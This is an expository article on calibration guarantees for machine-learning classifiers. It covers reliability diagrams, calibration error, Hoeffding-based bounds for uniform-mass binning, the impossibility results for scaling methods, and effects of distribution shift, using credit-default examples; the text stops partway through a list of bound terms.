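# Calibration guarantees for machine-learning models and the assumptions they rest on

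## What a calibration guarantee says and what a calibration curve shows

Many machine-learning models answer a yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a tumour is malignant. A model is calibrated if these numbers match how often the event happens, so that, for example, the event happens in 70% of the cases to which the model gives 70%. Weather forecasters worked with this idea decades before machine-learning researchers did. Trained models are often miscalibrated. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, attribute this partly to overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data), which is common in neural networks, and partly to models that are too simple for their data.

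The usual evidence that a model is calibrated is a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against scores for one finite sample. A calibration guarantee is a proved statement that, if named assumptions hold, the model's departure from calibration stays within a stated bound with a stated probability. The two are easy to confuse because both start from labelled data. A curve can look good for a badly calibrated model or bad for a perfectly calibrated one. A guarantee may be correctly proved and still not apply to the cases the model is used on.

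### The calibration function and calibration error

Write s for the model's score on a case, and Y for the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not. The calibration function

η(s) = P(Y = 1 | score = s)

is the true frequency of the event among all cases with score s. "All cases" means the whole population from which cases come, so no finite sample reveals η exactly. Perfect calibration means that η(s) = s for every score the model gives.

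Cases with the same score can differ. Two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%, because they sort the days into different groups, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. A calibrated score is still a sound basis for decisions. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the score is calibrated, applying this threshold to it is the best rule for a person who sees only the score, even if a better forecaster exists. If the score is miscalibrated, the right threshold depends on η, which the person does not know.

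The calibration error is the average distance between score and true frequency over the population, E|s − η(s)|. Much of the literature calls it the expected calibration error, or ECE. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give a model with only two outputs as an example. It gives 0.2 in 90% of cases, where the true rate is 0.3, and 0.8 in the other 10%, where the true rate is 0.6. Its calibration error is

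0.9 × |0.2 − 0.3| + 0.1 × |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

The largest error at any score is 0.2. If a bank refuses loans only to applicants who score 0.8, the error that affects those applicants is 0.2. The average error of 0.11 comes mostly from people the bank would accept.

### Drawing a calibration curve

To draw the curve, an analyst takes labelled cases not used in training and sorts them by score into bins, commonly ten of equal width. For each bin, the analyst plots the fraction of cases in which the event happened against the mean score. Points on the diagonal show agreement, and points below it show scores that are too high. Averaging the gaps between the fraction and the mean score, with each bin weighted by its number of cases, gives the binned estimate of the calibration error. Software and papers usually call this estimate the "expected calibration error" too, although *Classifier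 Calibration* (2021), a survey, uses "estimated" instead because the number comes from a sample.

Bins are needed because a model with continuous output rarely gives the same score twice. Without them, nearly every score has only one case, so the observed frequency at that score is either 0 or 1. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3 and a forecaster reports each one exactly. The unbinned error is still at least 1/3 on any sample, however large.

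Binning solves that problem but introduces two others. The first is that errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 score 0.61 and have a true rate of 0.70, while the other half score 0.69 and have a true rate of 0.60. The mean score and the mean rate are both 0.65, so the bin sits exactly on the diagonal, even though every score in it is off by 0.09 and the model ranks the two halves in the wrong order. The second problem is that a slightly different number of bins can change the diagram drastically. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting such diagrams, lists both among their standing problems.

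More data does not stop errors within a bin from cancelling. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that binning can never raise the population error, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. Binning can, however, lower the error by a large amount. In one of their examples, the event is certain for the middle half of cases and impossible for the rest, while the model's scores rise steadily from just below 0.5 to just above it. If the scores run from 0.48 to 0.52, the calibration error is 0.5, but two bins that meet at 0.5 give an estimate of 0.01, even with unlimited data.

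The second problem, noise, has the opposite effect and tends to make calibration error look larger than it is. A forecaster who gives 0.5 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated. But with 100 tosses in the bin, the observed frequency of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so the curve shows a gap of about 0.04 on average, although the true gap is zero. Chance deviations in different bins don't cancel, because the binned estimate takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. As *V-ECE* (2026) notes, the usual estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. The average gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of labels in the bin, so with 10,000 tosses it is about 0.004.

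Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets more of the error cancel within each bin. Chatterjee and Barber ran four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews and compared binned estimates with a reference value estimated from 50,000 reviews. Bins of about 20 labels each persistently overstated the error. Ten fixed bins worked well for only two of the four classifiers, and the right number of bins depends on the shape of η, which is unknown. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the balance for a related problem, in which the model forecasts a whole distribution and the test checks whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast percentiles. His example has 5,000 outcomes and a deviation that swings up and down 50 times across the range. Ten equal bins would each cover five full swings, so the deviation would cancel within each bin and go undetected. By his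 formula, the best test can keep the sum of its two error probabilities to 0.1 with at most 303 bins.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) presents a better diagram, in which isotonic regression chooses the bins by fitting the best curve that never falls as the score rises. This removes the analyst's arbitrary choices. A later paper on the same kind of diagram, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), deals with noise by adding consistency bands, which show how far the curve could stray by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Cancellation is harder to remove, because the fitted curve cannot fall where the true rate does. In the example with 0.61 and 0.69, isotonic regression would pool the two groups at 0.65 and show a gap of 0.04 for each, where the true gap is 0.09.

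### The parts of a guarantee

The simplest useful guarantee needs 150 labels and one inequality. Gupta and Ramdas study recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores with a calibration set, that is, labelled data kept out of training. As an instructive extreme, they discard the model's scores altogether and output the same number for every case: the fraction of the 150 labelled cases in which the event happened. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent 0-or-1 outcomes can stray from the true rate:

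P(|average − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.1 with n = 150 gives ε ≈ 0.1. So with probability at least 90%, the constant output lies within 0.1 of the true rate. Because the new model has only one output value, its entire calibration error is the distance between that value and the true rate.

| Part of the guarantee | In this example |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | The calibration error of the constant forecast |
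| Tolerance ε | 0.1 |
| Failure probability α | 0.1 |
| What the probability is over | The draw of the 150 labelled cases |
| Assumptions | Labelled and future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution |
| Version of the model covered | The constant computed from these 150 labels, and not the original model |

The quantity bounded deserves the closest reading, because a valid bound on one quantity may be worthless for another. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for bins fixed in advance, the population value of the binned error exceeds the binned estimate by at most √(2·log(1/α)/n), with probability at least 1 − α. With 10,000 labels and α = 0.05 that margin is about 0.024. The theorem is true of the model with scores between 0.48 and 0.52, and would certify a small binned error for it, while its calibration error is 0.5. (For scores that vary continuously, no comparable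 certificate for the calibration error itself can exist without further assumptions.)

Halving the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of labels needed, from 150 to about 600. Cutting the failure probability α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it only to about 265, because the number of labels grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The 90% describes how the procedure performs over many possible calibration sets. For any particular set of 150 labels, the constant either lies within 0.1 of the truth or it does not, and an analyst who has drawn an unlucky set will not know it.

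The guarantee also does not carry over from one version of a model to the next. Gupta and Ramdas treat the original model as fixed, and their bounds apply to the recalibrated output, so a team that retrains the model needs to calibrate it again. If the team tries twenty adjustments on the same labels and keeps the one that looks best, it cannot use a bound proved for a single adjustment chosen beforehand.

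A distribution-free guarantee holds for every data distribution, and a finite-sample guarantee holds at the actual number of labels, not only in the limit of infinitely many. The bound with 150 labels is both. For recalibration, a distribution-free guarantee requires the model to output a limited set of distinct values, and the credit-default case shows why. Distribution-free guarantees still rest on other assumptions, as the fifth row of the table shows.

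### Independence, exchangeability and shift

Hoeffding's inequality assumes i.i.d. sampling, meaning that each sample is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Repeated rolls of one die are an example, because the chances are the same on each roll and no roll affects another.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. sampling, since it requires only that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can be dependent. For example, cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because the ace of spades cannot appear again once it has been dealt.

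This weaker assumption is enough to determine how a new case is likely to rank among earlier ones. Suppose we have 99 labelled cases and one new case, and each has a number, such as the size of the model's error on it, with no ties. Suppose also that we know the hundred numbers but not which case each belongs to. Under exchangeability, all 100! ways of matching numbers to cases are equally probable. Any particular number belongs to the new case in 99! of them, so the probability that the new case has that number is 99!/100! = 1/100. The new case's number is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95/100.

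The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues build conformal prediction on it, which outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. However, the way the numbers are computed must treat all hundred cases alike. If the model had trained on the 99, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its error on the new case, which would break the symmetry. The calibration set therefore has to stay out of training.

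The symmetry also fails under distribution shift, a difference between the data behind the guarantee and the data the model encounters in use. A commuter who times 99 drives to work in summer can predict a fair amount about the hundredth summer drive. But a drive through a January snowstorm will probably be the slowest of the hundred, rather than being equally likely to take any rank. The mathematics is still correct, but its premise is false, which only data from January could reveal. Detecting a shift in a deployed model likewise requires at least new cases, and often new labels, which may arrive months late or never.

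### Marginal and conditional guarantees

Even with every assumption in place, a guarantee may hold only on average over the cases drawn. Gupta and Ramdas call a recalibration procedure marginally calibrated at (ε, α) if

P(|η(s) − s| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of a new case with score s. A procedure is conditionally calibrated if

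P(|η(s) − s| ≤ ε for every score s the model can give) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability covers the calibration set alone.

The model with outputs 0.2 and 0.8 shows how much the difference between the two conditions matters. Its error is 0.1 for 90% of cases, so it meets the marginal condition at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, but it meets the conditional one only if ε is at least 0.2. A marginal guarantee allows all the failures to fall on cases with the same score, as they do here at 0.8, and to recur at that score in new cases.

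A model's scores can be calibrated conditional on the output value and still be wrong for a group of people. Suppose that nine-tenths of the patients with a score of 0.30 have a true risk of 0.28, and that the remaining tenth, who share something in their medical history, have a risk of 0.48. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.30, so the score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu use a similar case to argue that a doctor should not trust such a predictor for the smaller group. Anyone claiming conditional calibration therefore has to say whether it is conditional on the output value, the class or the group.

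A pooled calibration curve can hide miscalibration within groups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a binned calibration error estimate of 0.073 over 1,065 test items, with the pooled curve close to the diagonal. Estimating the error separately for each question type and then averaging gave 0.143. The model was overconfident by 0.22 on one type and underconfident by 0.05 on another. Some of the increase is probably noise, because splitting the items leaves fewer labels in each bin, which inflates the estimate. But chance alone could explain a gap of 0.22 only if that group were very small.

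### Calibration without sharpness

A calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan for tomorrow. The forecasts lack sharpness, or refinement, which is how far predictions depart from the overall base rate. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example from the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in which two weather forecasters are both calibrated, though one of them gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day.

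The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, takes in both properties. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) recalls its split into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness:

E(s − Y)² = E(s − η(s))² + E[η(s)(1 − η(s))].

The second term is small when the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones. For the model with outputs 0.2 and 0.8, the terms are 0.013 and 0.213, for a total of 0.226 (lower is better). A constant forecast of 0.33, the base rate in that population, scores 0.221, slightly better than the model even though it doesn't distinguish between cases. Correcting the model's two outputs to 0.3 and 0.6 reduces the first term to zero and leaves a total of 0.213, the best of the three scores. This kind of recalibration removes the calibration error without changing how well the model separates cases.

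Measured calibration error doesn't show how informative a model's predictions are. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the calibration measures in use before their own, replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never raises the measured error on any sample and often lowers it. Choosing the model with the lowest error therefore tends to favour the least informative one. A guarantee that bounds only calibration error also favours less informative models, because they need fewer labels to meet it. For the constant forecast, 150 labels were enough because it had only one value to get right. A model with two outputs needs enough labels for each, roughly 300 in all by Gupta and Ramdas's estimate, and each further distinction between cases requires more.

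## Credit default scores grouped into bins, with a guarantee for any data distribution

A lender's default model may give almost every applicant a different score. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that no recalibration method can keep all those scores distinct and also be calibrated for every data distribution, even with unlimited labels. To get a guarantee that holds for any distribution, the lender has to merge some scores, for example by sorting applicants into ten bins and assigning everyone in a bin the same probability of default.

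### Why scaling methods cannot have such a guarantee

The theorem rules out some of the most popular recalibration methods. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, passes each score s through a logistic curve:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·logit(s)))), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)).

The analyst chooses the constants a and b to best fit the calibration labels. Temperature scaling, a common choice for neural networks, fixes a at 0 and sets b to 1/T, so only the "temperature" T is left to fit. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.5 doesn't change. Both methods need less calibration data than more flexible ones because they fit so few constants, but they never merge two different scores into one.

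Gupta and colleagues prove that no such method has a tolerance ε that shrinks to zero for every model and every distribution as labels accumulate, when the failure probability α is fixed below 0.5. Their proof starts from a link between calibration and confidence intervals. If a score s lies within ε of the true frequency η(s) with probability 90%, then the interval from s − ε to s + ε contains η(s) with the same probability. Conversely, the midpoints of such intervals can serve as calibrated scores, with ε equal to half the width of the widest interval. A small ε therefore requires narrow intervals for η.

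When every borrower has a different score, narrow intervals are impossible without further assumptions. To see why, compare two populations. In the first, every borrower has a 50% chance of default, whatever the score. The second is a fixed list of ten billion borrowers sampled from the first, each with a unique score and a settled outcome. Since only one borrower on the list has any given score, η(s) is either 0 or 1 at every score. Yet 5,000 random draws from the list look just like 5,000 draws from the first population unless the same borrower comes up twice, which has a probability of about 0.1%. (Angelopoulos and colleagues use this device in their own impossibility proofs, and the list can be as long as the proof needs.)

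A guarantee for every distribution must hold for the list, where an interval that contains η(s) contains the borrower's actual outcome, so at least 90% of the intervals must contain the outcome. Because the method cannot distinguish the two populations, its intervals must also contain the outcome at least 90% of the time in the first population, where outcomes are coin tosses. That is possible only if at least 80% of the intervals stretch from 0 to 1. The general lower bound that Gupta and colleagues prove is smaller. For some distribution, the average width is at least 0.5 − α. With α = 0.1, ε is therefore at least 0.2, however many labels the lender collects.

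Platt scaling can't avoid this limit because it only relabels the scores. Knowing a borrower's new score is equivalent to knowing the old one, so the true frequencies are just as hard to estimate. Binning avoids the limit by giving everyone in a bin the same output. The true frequency for that output is then an average over many borrowers, which can be estimated from a sample.

Platt scaling may work very well on a lender's data if the true frequencies follow a logistic curve, and the theorem doesn't show that it works badly for any particular lender. Gupta and Ramdas leave open whether scaling methods have guarantees under some weak assumption about the distribution.

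Platt scaling can also fail under a more forgiving measure than the theorem's calibration error, which can jump when scores change by a tiny amount. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose cutoff calibration error. For each range of scores, it averages outcome minus score over the whole population, counting cases outside the range as zero, and it then takes the largest absolute value across all ranges. Labelled data are enough to estimate it, even for continuous scores. Isotonic regression has a finite-sample bound on this error, but Rossellini and colleagues report a counterexample in which Platt scaling fails to control it even in the limit.

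Their simulations use true rates that mix a straight line with a parabola, and the parabola alone is enough to show how Platt scaling can fail. Suppose scores x are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true rate is (1 − 2x)², which is high at both ends and zero in the middle. The best logistic fit predicts 1/3 for every score. In any finite sample the fitted slope is slightly off zero, so with enough labels Platt scaling gives every borrower a different number very close to 1/3. But the middle 58% of borrowers default 11% of the time, and the rest default 64% of the time. The calibration error is about 0.26 and the cutoff calibration error about 0.13, and more labels don't reduce either.

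### Uniform-mass binning

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed uniform-mass binning in 2001, calling it histogram binning. The version that Gupta and Ramdas analyse works as follows with 5,000 labelled borrowers and ten bins.

1. Score the 5,000 borrowers with the existing model and sort them from lowest score to highest.
2. Use the scores at ranks 500, 1,000, 1,500 and so on up to 4,500 as the edges between bins.
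3. In each bin, compute the fraction of borrowers who defaulted, leaving out the borrowers whose scores form the edges. This leaves 499 or 500 in each bin.
4. Give each new applicant the fraction for the bin that contains the applicant's score.

Bins with equal numbers of borrowers ensure that every output comes from roughly the same number of labels. Bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, would be simpler, but some might contain only a handful of borrowers.

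For n labels, B bins and failure probability α, Gupta and Ramdas prove that all B outputs lie within

ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of their true frequencies, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the calibration set. Here log is the natural logarithm and ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. With n = 5,000, B = 10 and α = 0.1, this gives

ε = √( log(200) / (2 × 499) ) = √(5.298/998) ≈ 0.073.

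The guarantee is conditional on the output value, so the 0.073 bound applies to all ten bins at once, including the worst. It also bounds the calibration error, which is an average of the ten bins' errors and so cannot exceed the largest. The calibration error is usually smaller. Gupta and Ramdas show that its mean over possible calibration sets is at most about √(B/2n), which is 0.032 here.

### Why the same labels can set the edges and the rates

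The method uses the same 5,000 borrowers to set the bin edges and to estimate the default rate in each bin. Statisticians usually avoid such reuse because it can destroy the independence that Hoeffding's inequality needs, so the proof has to address it. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part for the edges and the other for the default rates.

Gupta and Ramdas show that splitting is unnecessary, using a known property of sorted samples. Suppose the 1,000th lowest score is 0.12 and the 1,500th is 0.15, with 499 borrowers between them. From the two edges, we know only that these borrowers' scores are between 0.12 and 0.15. Taken in no particular order, they behave exactly like 499 fresh, independent draws from all borrowers with scores in that range. Each therefore defaults independently, with probability equal to the bin's true default rate. Step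 3 leaves out the borrowers at the edges because we know their exact scores, so they are not fresh draws.

Hoeffding's inequality now applies to each bin separately. For one bin, the probability that the observed rate misses the true rate by more than 0.073 is at most

2·exp(−2 × 499 × 0.073²) ≈ 0.01.

The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With ten bins, that sum is 0.1. If two bins have the same output, the true frequency for that output is a weighted average of the two bins' true rates. Both rates lie within 0.073 of the output, so their average does too.

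Zadrozny and Elkan's original method includes the borrower at the upper edge of each bin except the last. One extra label can change a bin's rate by at most 1/⌊n/B⌋, which is 0.002 here, so the bound rises only to about 0.075. The proof also assumes that no two borrowers have the same score. A lender whose model produces ties can break them by adding a random number as small as 10⁻²⁰ to each score.

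The argument requires the bin edges to depend only on the scores. If an analyst sees the ten default rates and then moves an edge to make the rates look smoother, the analyst has used the labels to choose the bins, and the 499 borrowers between two edges can no longer be treated as fresh draws.

### How many bins to use

More bins let the lender distinguish between more groups of borrowers, but each bin has fewer labels, and the union bound must cover more possible failures. The table shows the effect for 5,000 labels and α = 0.1.

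| Bins | Labels per bin, at least | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 999 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 499 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 249 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.278 |

The loss comes almost entirely from having fewer labels in each bin, although the number of bins also appears inside the logarithm. To have 20 bins and keep ε at 0.073, the lender would need about 11,300 labels, somewhat more than twice as many. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, though they describe the choice as subjective.

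A tolerance of 0.073 may be too loose for borrowers who are unlikely to default. If 25 of the 499 borrowers in a bin default, the output is 0.05 and the guarantee allows a true rate anywhere from 0 to about 0.12. That range is of little use to a lender that prices loans differently at 3% and 6% default risk. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it must also hold for true rates near 0.5, where outcomes vary most.

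Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits adapt to the observed rate. At the same failure probability, they give a range of about 0.03 to 0.08 for the true rate in this bin. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on checking language models' reasoning, combines these limits with the same fact about sorted samples. Gupta and Ramdas tried the limits on credit data with 1,000 labels and reported results nearly identical to Hoeffding's, so the gain may be small except in bins where defaults are rare.

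### The test on credit-card records

Gupta and Ramdas tested the method on a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients, where the task is to predict default. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records and used another 5,000 for Platt scaling. They then drew a calibration set of up to 10,000 records and a test set of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000, and repeated this draw for a total of 100 runs. In each run they formed ten bins and measured the share of test clients whose output was within ε of the observed default rate for that output.

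They compared two versions of uniform-mass binning. The first uses half of the calibration set to choose the bin boundaries and the other half to estimate the default rate in each bin, while the second uses the whole set for both. They aimed for a marginal guarantee with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, meaning that, with probability at least 90%, a new borrower's predicted default probability is within 0.1 of the true default rate among borrowers with the same prediction.

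| Method and target, with ten bins | Labels the proof requires | Labels that sufficed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Split calibration set, marginal | about 17,500 | 1,000 |
| Same labels used twice, marginal | about 1,500 | 500 |
| Same labels used twice, every output value | about 2,900 | not stated |

The marginal guarantee needs fewer labels than the guarantee for every output value because a new borrower falls into only one bin. The proof therefore doesn't need a union bound, and log(2/α) replaces log(2B/α) in the formula. With 1,500 labels, the formula gives 0.1003, just above the target of 0.1, and 1,510 labels bring it below. The 2,900 figure is for Zadrozny and Elkan's original method. Without the edge borrowers, 2,660 labels are enough.

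Gupta and Ramdas calculated that the split version needs about 17,500 labels: 8,000 to place the bin edges and 9,500 to estimate the rates. The 8,000 figure assumes that a constant in the proof could be reduced to 100, but the published proof requires at least 2,000. With a constant of 2,000, placing the edges alone would take about 166,000 labels. The older guarantee was therefore of little practical use to a lender with a few thousand labels, even though the method worked well with 1,000.

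The new bound came much closer to the measured results, at least for calibration sets of 3,000 or more. With 7,000 labels, the share of test borrowers within tolerance dipped slightly below the guaranteed share in places. Gupta and Ramdas attribute this to noise in the test set, which tends to inflate the measured gaps. The 5,000 test cases were too few to check the theorem at that calibration size.

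In the same experiment, equal-width bins and isotonic regression did well on the marginal measure but poorly on the conditional one, because a few of their bins held very few borrowers and had large errors. With only 1,000 labels, a hybrid that averages the Platt-scaled scores in each bin instead of the outcomes did better than uniform-mass binning on both measures. The hybrid benefits from the many labels used to train the model, but any error in the logistic curve carries over to its estimates, so it has no distribution-free guarantee.

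These results come from one dataset and one model. The records were drawn at random from a single pool, so the independence assumption holds by construction. The experiment therefore tests how tight the bound is when its assumptions hold, but it can't show whether they will hold for next year's borrowers.

### Extensions to other bins and other data

Recent work has mostly extended this guarantee rather than tightened it. The largest extension is to isotonic regression, which the proof above does not cover because the method uses the labels to choose its bins. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first nontrivial distribution-free bound on the calibration error of isotonic regression in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*.

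The proof first counts the distinct values that isotonic regression can output. Each output is the fraction of defaults in a block of neighbouring borrowers. Small blocks allow only a few fractions: 0 and 1 need one borrower each, 1/2 needs two, and 1/3 and 2/3 need three each. Producing many distinct outputs therefore requires many large blocks, so the number of labelled borrowers limits the number of outputs. With 18 labelled borrowers, isotonic regression can produce at most seven values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. For large n, the maximum is close to 0.88 × n^(2/3), or about 258 values from 5,000 labelled borrowers.

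Because the number of blocks grows more slowly than n, the average block gets larger as labels accumulate, and the calibration error shrinks to zero for every distribution. The bound falls only at a rate of roughly n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many labels, compared with four times for a fixed number of uniform-mass bins. The bound covers only the average error, so the output for a small block of borrowers can still be badly wrong.

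Two other papers relax assumptions about the labels. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) extends the binning guarantee to image pixels, whose labels depend on one another. Loan defaults can also be dependent, as when a factory closes and many of its workers miss payments together. 499 such borrowers provide less information than 499 independent ones, so the 0.073 is too small. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a guarantee for fixed bins when the labels may be wrong.

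### What the lender gives up

Binning discards the ranking within each bin. If one bin covers scores from 0.12 to 0.15, the applicants at both ends get the same probability, even if the model is right that one is riskier. The lender can keep the original scores and use them to order applicants within a bin, but the guarantee doesn't cover the differences between those scores. It also doesn't apply to the original model, since bounding a model's error without binning its outputs is a separate problem.

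*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that using too few bins reduces the model's predictive power, while using too many makes its calibration worse. In the extreme case of one bin per borrower, the outputs match the calibration labels perfectly but perform poorly on new borrowers.

With a suitable number of bins, grouping scores can lose little accuracy on average. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) measures this with proper losses, which are penalties, such as the Brier score, that a forecaster minimizes in expectation by reporting the true probability. It proves that uniform-mass binning reduces every such loss at least as much as the best adjustment from a class that generalizes monotone curves. The richer that class is, the more bins the result requires. The guarantee is an average over all borrowers, so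 it is of little help to a lender choosing between two applicants in the same bin.

### When the borrowers or the economy change

Even a distribution-free guarantee assumes that the distribution stays the same. Lenders often violate this assumption. They learn whether a borrower defaults only if they granted the loan, so their labels come from approved applicants. If they apply the binned scores to all applicants, the new cases come from a different population and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

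Gupta and colleagues show that a lender can sometimes correct for a change in the mix of applicants. Suppose young applicants become more common, but the default risk for applicants with the same features, as seen by the model, doesn't change. The lender can then weight each labelled borrower by how much more or less common such applicants have become. If the weights are known exactly and lie between L and U, the weighted default rates have a distribution-free guarantee on the new population. The weighting multiplies the bound by (U/L)². If some applicants are twice as common as before and others half as common, U/L is 4, the factor is 16, and keeping the same ε takes 256 times as many labels. In practice the lender has to estimate the weights, and for estimated weights Gupta and colleagues prove calibration only in the limit of unlimited data.

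Weighting doesn't help if the economy changes the risk itself. Suppose a bin has an output of 0.15 and a recession doubles the default rate of everyone in it. The applicants look the same and get the same scores, but their true default rate is now about 0.30. The output is off by about 0.15, twice the tolerance of 0.073. Lenders need monitoring to detect the change and labels from the new conditions to correct for it. With ten bins and α = 0.1, restoring the tolerance would take another 5,000 borrowers whose outcomes are known.

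## Bounding the calibration error of a classifier already in use

A lender that has used a default model for years may only want to know how far its scores are from the true frequencies, not to sort them into bins. If the scores vary continuously, labelled data alone cannot answer this. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *T-Cal* that no finite sample is enough to detect miscalibration if all we know about the calibration function η is that it is continuous.

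Some researchers assume more about η, or alter the scores to make the assumption true, and then bound the calibration error. Others measure a different quantity that they can estimate from data, and work out which decisions it provides guarantees for.

### Why continuity is not enough

Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and let η be the true frequency of the outcome at each score. In the first of two populations, η equals the score everywhere. For the second, divide the range of scores into ten billion cells and toss a coin for each to decide whether η lies above or below the score inside it. The gap between η and the score grows steadily from zero at the edges of each cell to 0.4 in the middle, so η is continuous. The calibration error is the average gap, which is 0.2.

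As with the list of ten billion borrowers, a sample is almost never enough to tell the two populations apart. Among 10,000 labelled cases from the second, the probability that any two share a cell is about 0.5%. If none do, each label comes from a different cell, whose probability was equally likely to have been raised or lowered, so the chance of a positive label is the score. Any estimate of the calibration error must therefore be off by about 0.1 or more in at least one of the two populations. A larger sample doesn't remove the problem, because the cells can be made smaller.

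Chatterjee and Barber give a lower bound on the error in estimating the squared calibration error, E(s − η(s))². If a model's scores cover an interval around some value c, then for every estimator and every sample size there is a distribution for which the average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125. For scores close to 0.5, the squared calibration error lies between 0 and about 0.25, so an analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and answering 0.125.

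The theorem is about what we can guarantee before we know the distribution. For one fixed model and population, an estimate can converge to the true calibration error as the number of labels grows, and Chatterjee and Barber prove that theirs does. But nobody can say how many labels are enough without knowing how fast η oscillates. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) overstates the result of Lee and colleagues when it describes an error that persists even with infinite data.

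Lee and colleagues also show that calibration can be tested if η is smooth, meaning that its values at two nearby scores differ by at most a constant times some power of the distance between them. Their test sorts cases into bins of several widths, corrects for the noise that inflates binned estimates, and rejects perfect calibration if the deviation at any width is larger than chance would produce. The analyst doesn't need to know how smooth η is. A model that passes may still have an error too small for the sample to reveal, though, and the test's yes-or-no answer doesn't give the lender an upper bound on that error.

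### A limit on how much the calibration function swings

Ciosek and colleagues give two such bounds. One leaves the model unchanged and assumes that η has bounded total variation, which is the sum of all the rises and falls of a function. For example, a curve that climbs from 0.1 to 0.8 and then drops to 0.5 has a total variation of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. In the example with ten billion cells, the total variation is about 8 billion. A function that never falls and stays between 0 and 1 has a total variation of at most 1.

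The analyst has to supply a limit V on the total variation. Ciosek and colleagues argue for V = 1 because a classifier learns to separate positive cases from negative ones, so a higher score should mean a higher chance of a positive label. This assumption is reasonable for many models, but no finite sample can confirm it, even one with noiseless labels, because η could rise and fall between the observed scores. The true rate (1 − 2x)² from the credit example has a total variation of 2, so a bound computed with V = 1 would not be valid for it.

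The method starts from labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier and splits them into a fitting set and a checking set. On the fitting set, it fits a curve η̂ to the labels, with a penalty for every rise and fall. The result is a step function, so the method amounts to binning with edges that the data determine. The checking set then shows how far the scores are from the fitted curve. Since the distance from a score to η is at most the distance from the score to η̂ plus the distance from η̂ to η, the upper bound is the sum of four terms:

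- **Measured gap.** This is the average distance between score and fitted curve on the checking set.
- **Sampling margin.** The checking set is finite, so its average may fall below the population average. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that is tighter when the gaps vary little, limits the shortfall.
- **Fitting margin.** Noisy labels pull the fitted curve away from η. At the scores in the fitting set, the average distance is at most a quantity whose main part is √V × (2·log(4n/δ)/n)^(1/4), where n is the number of fitting labels and δ is the share of the failure probability given to this term.
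- **Transfer margin.** New scores fall between those in the fitting set, where the two curves could drift apart. This term grows with the total variation of η and η̂ combined.

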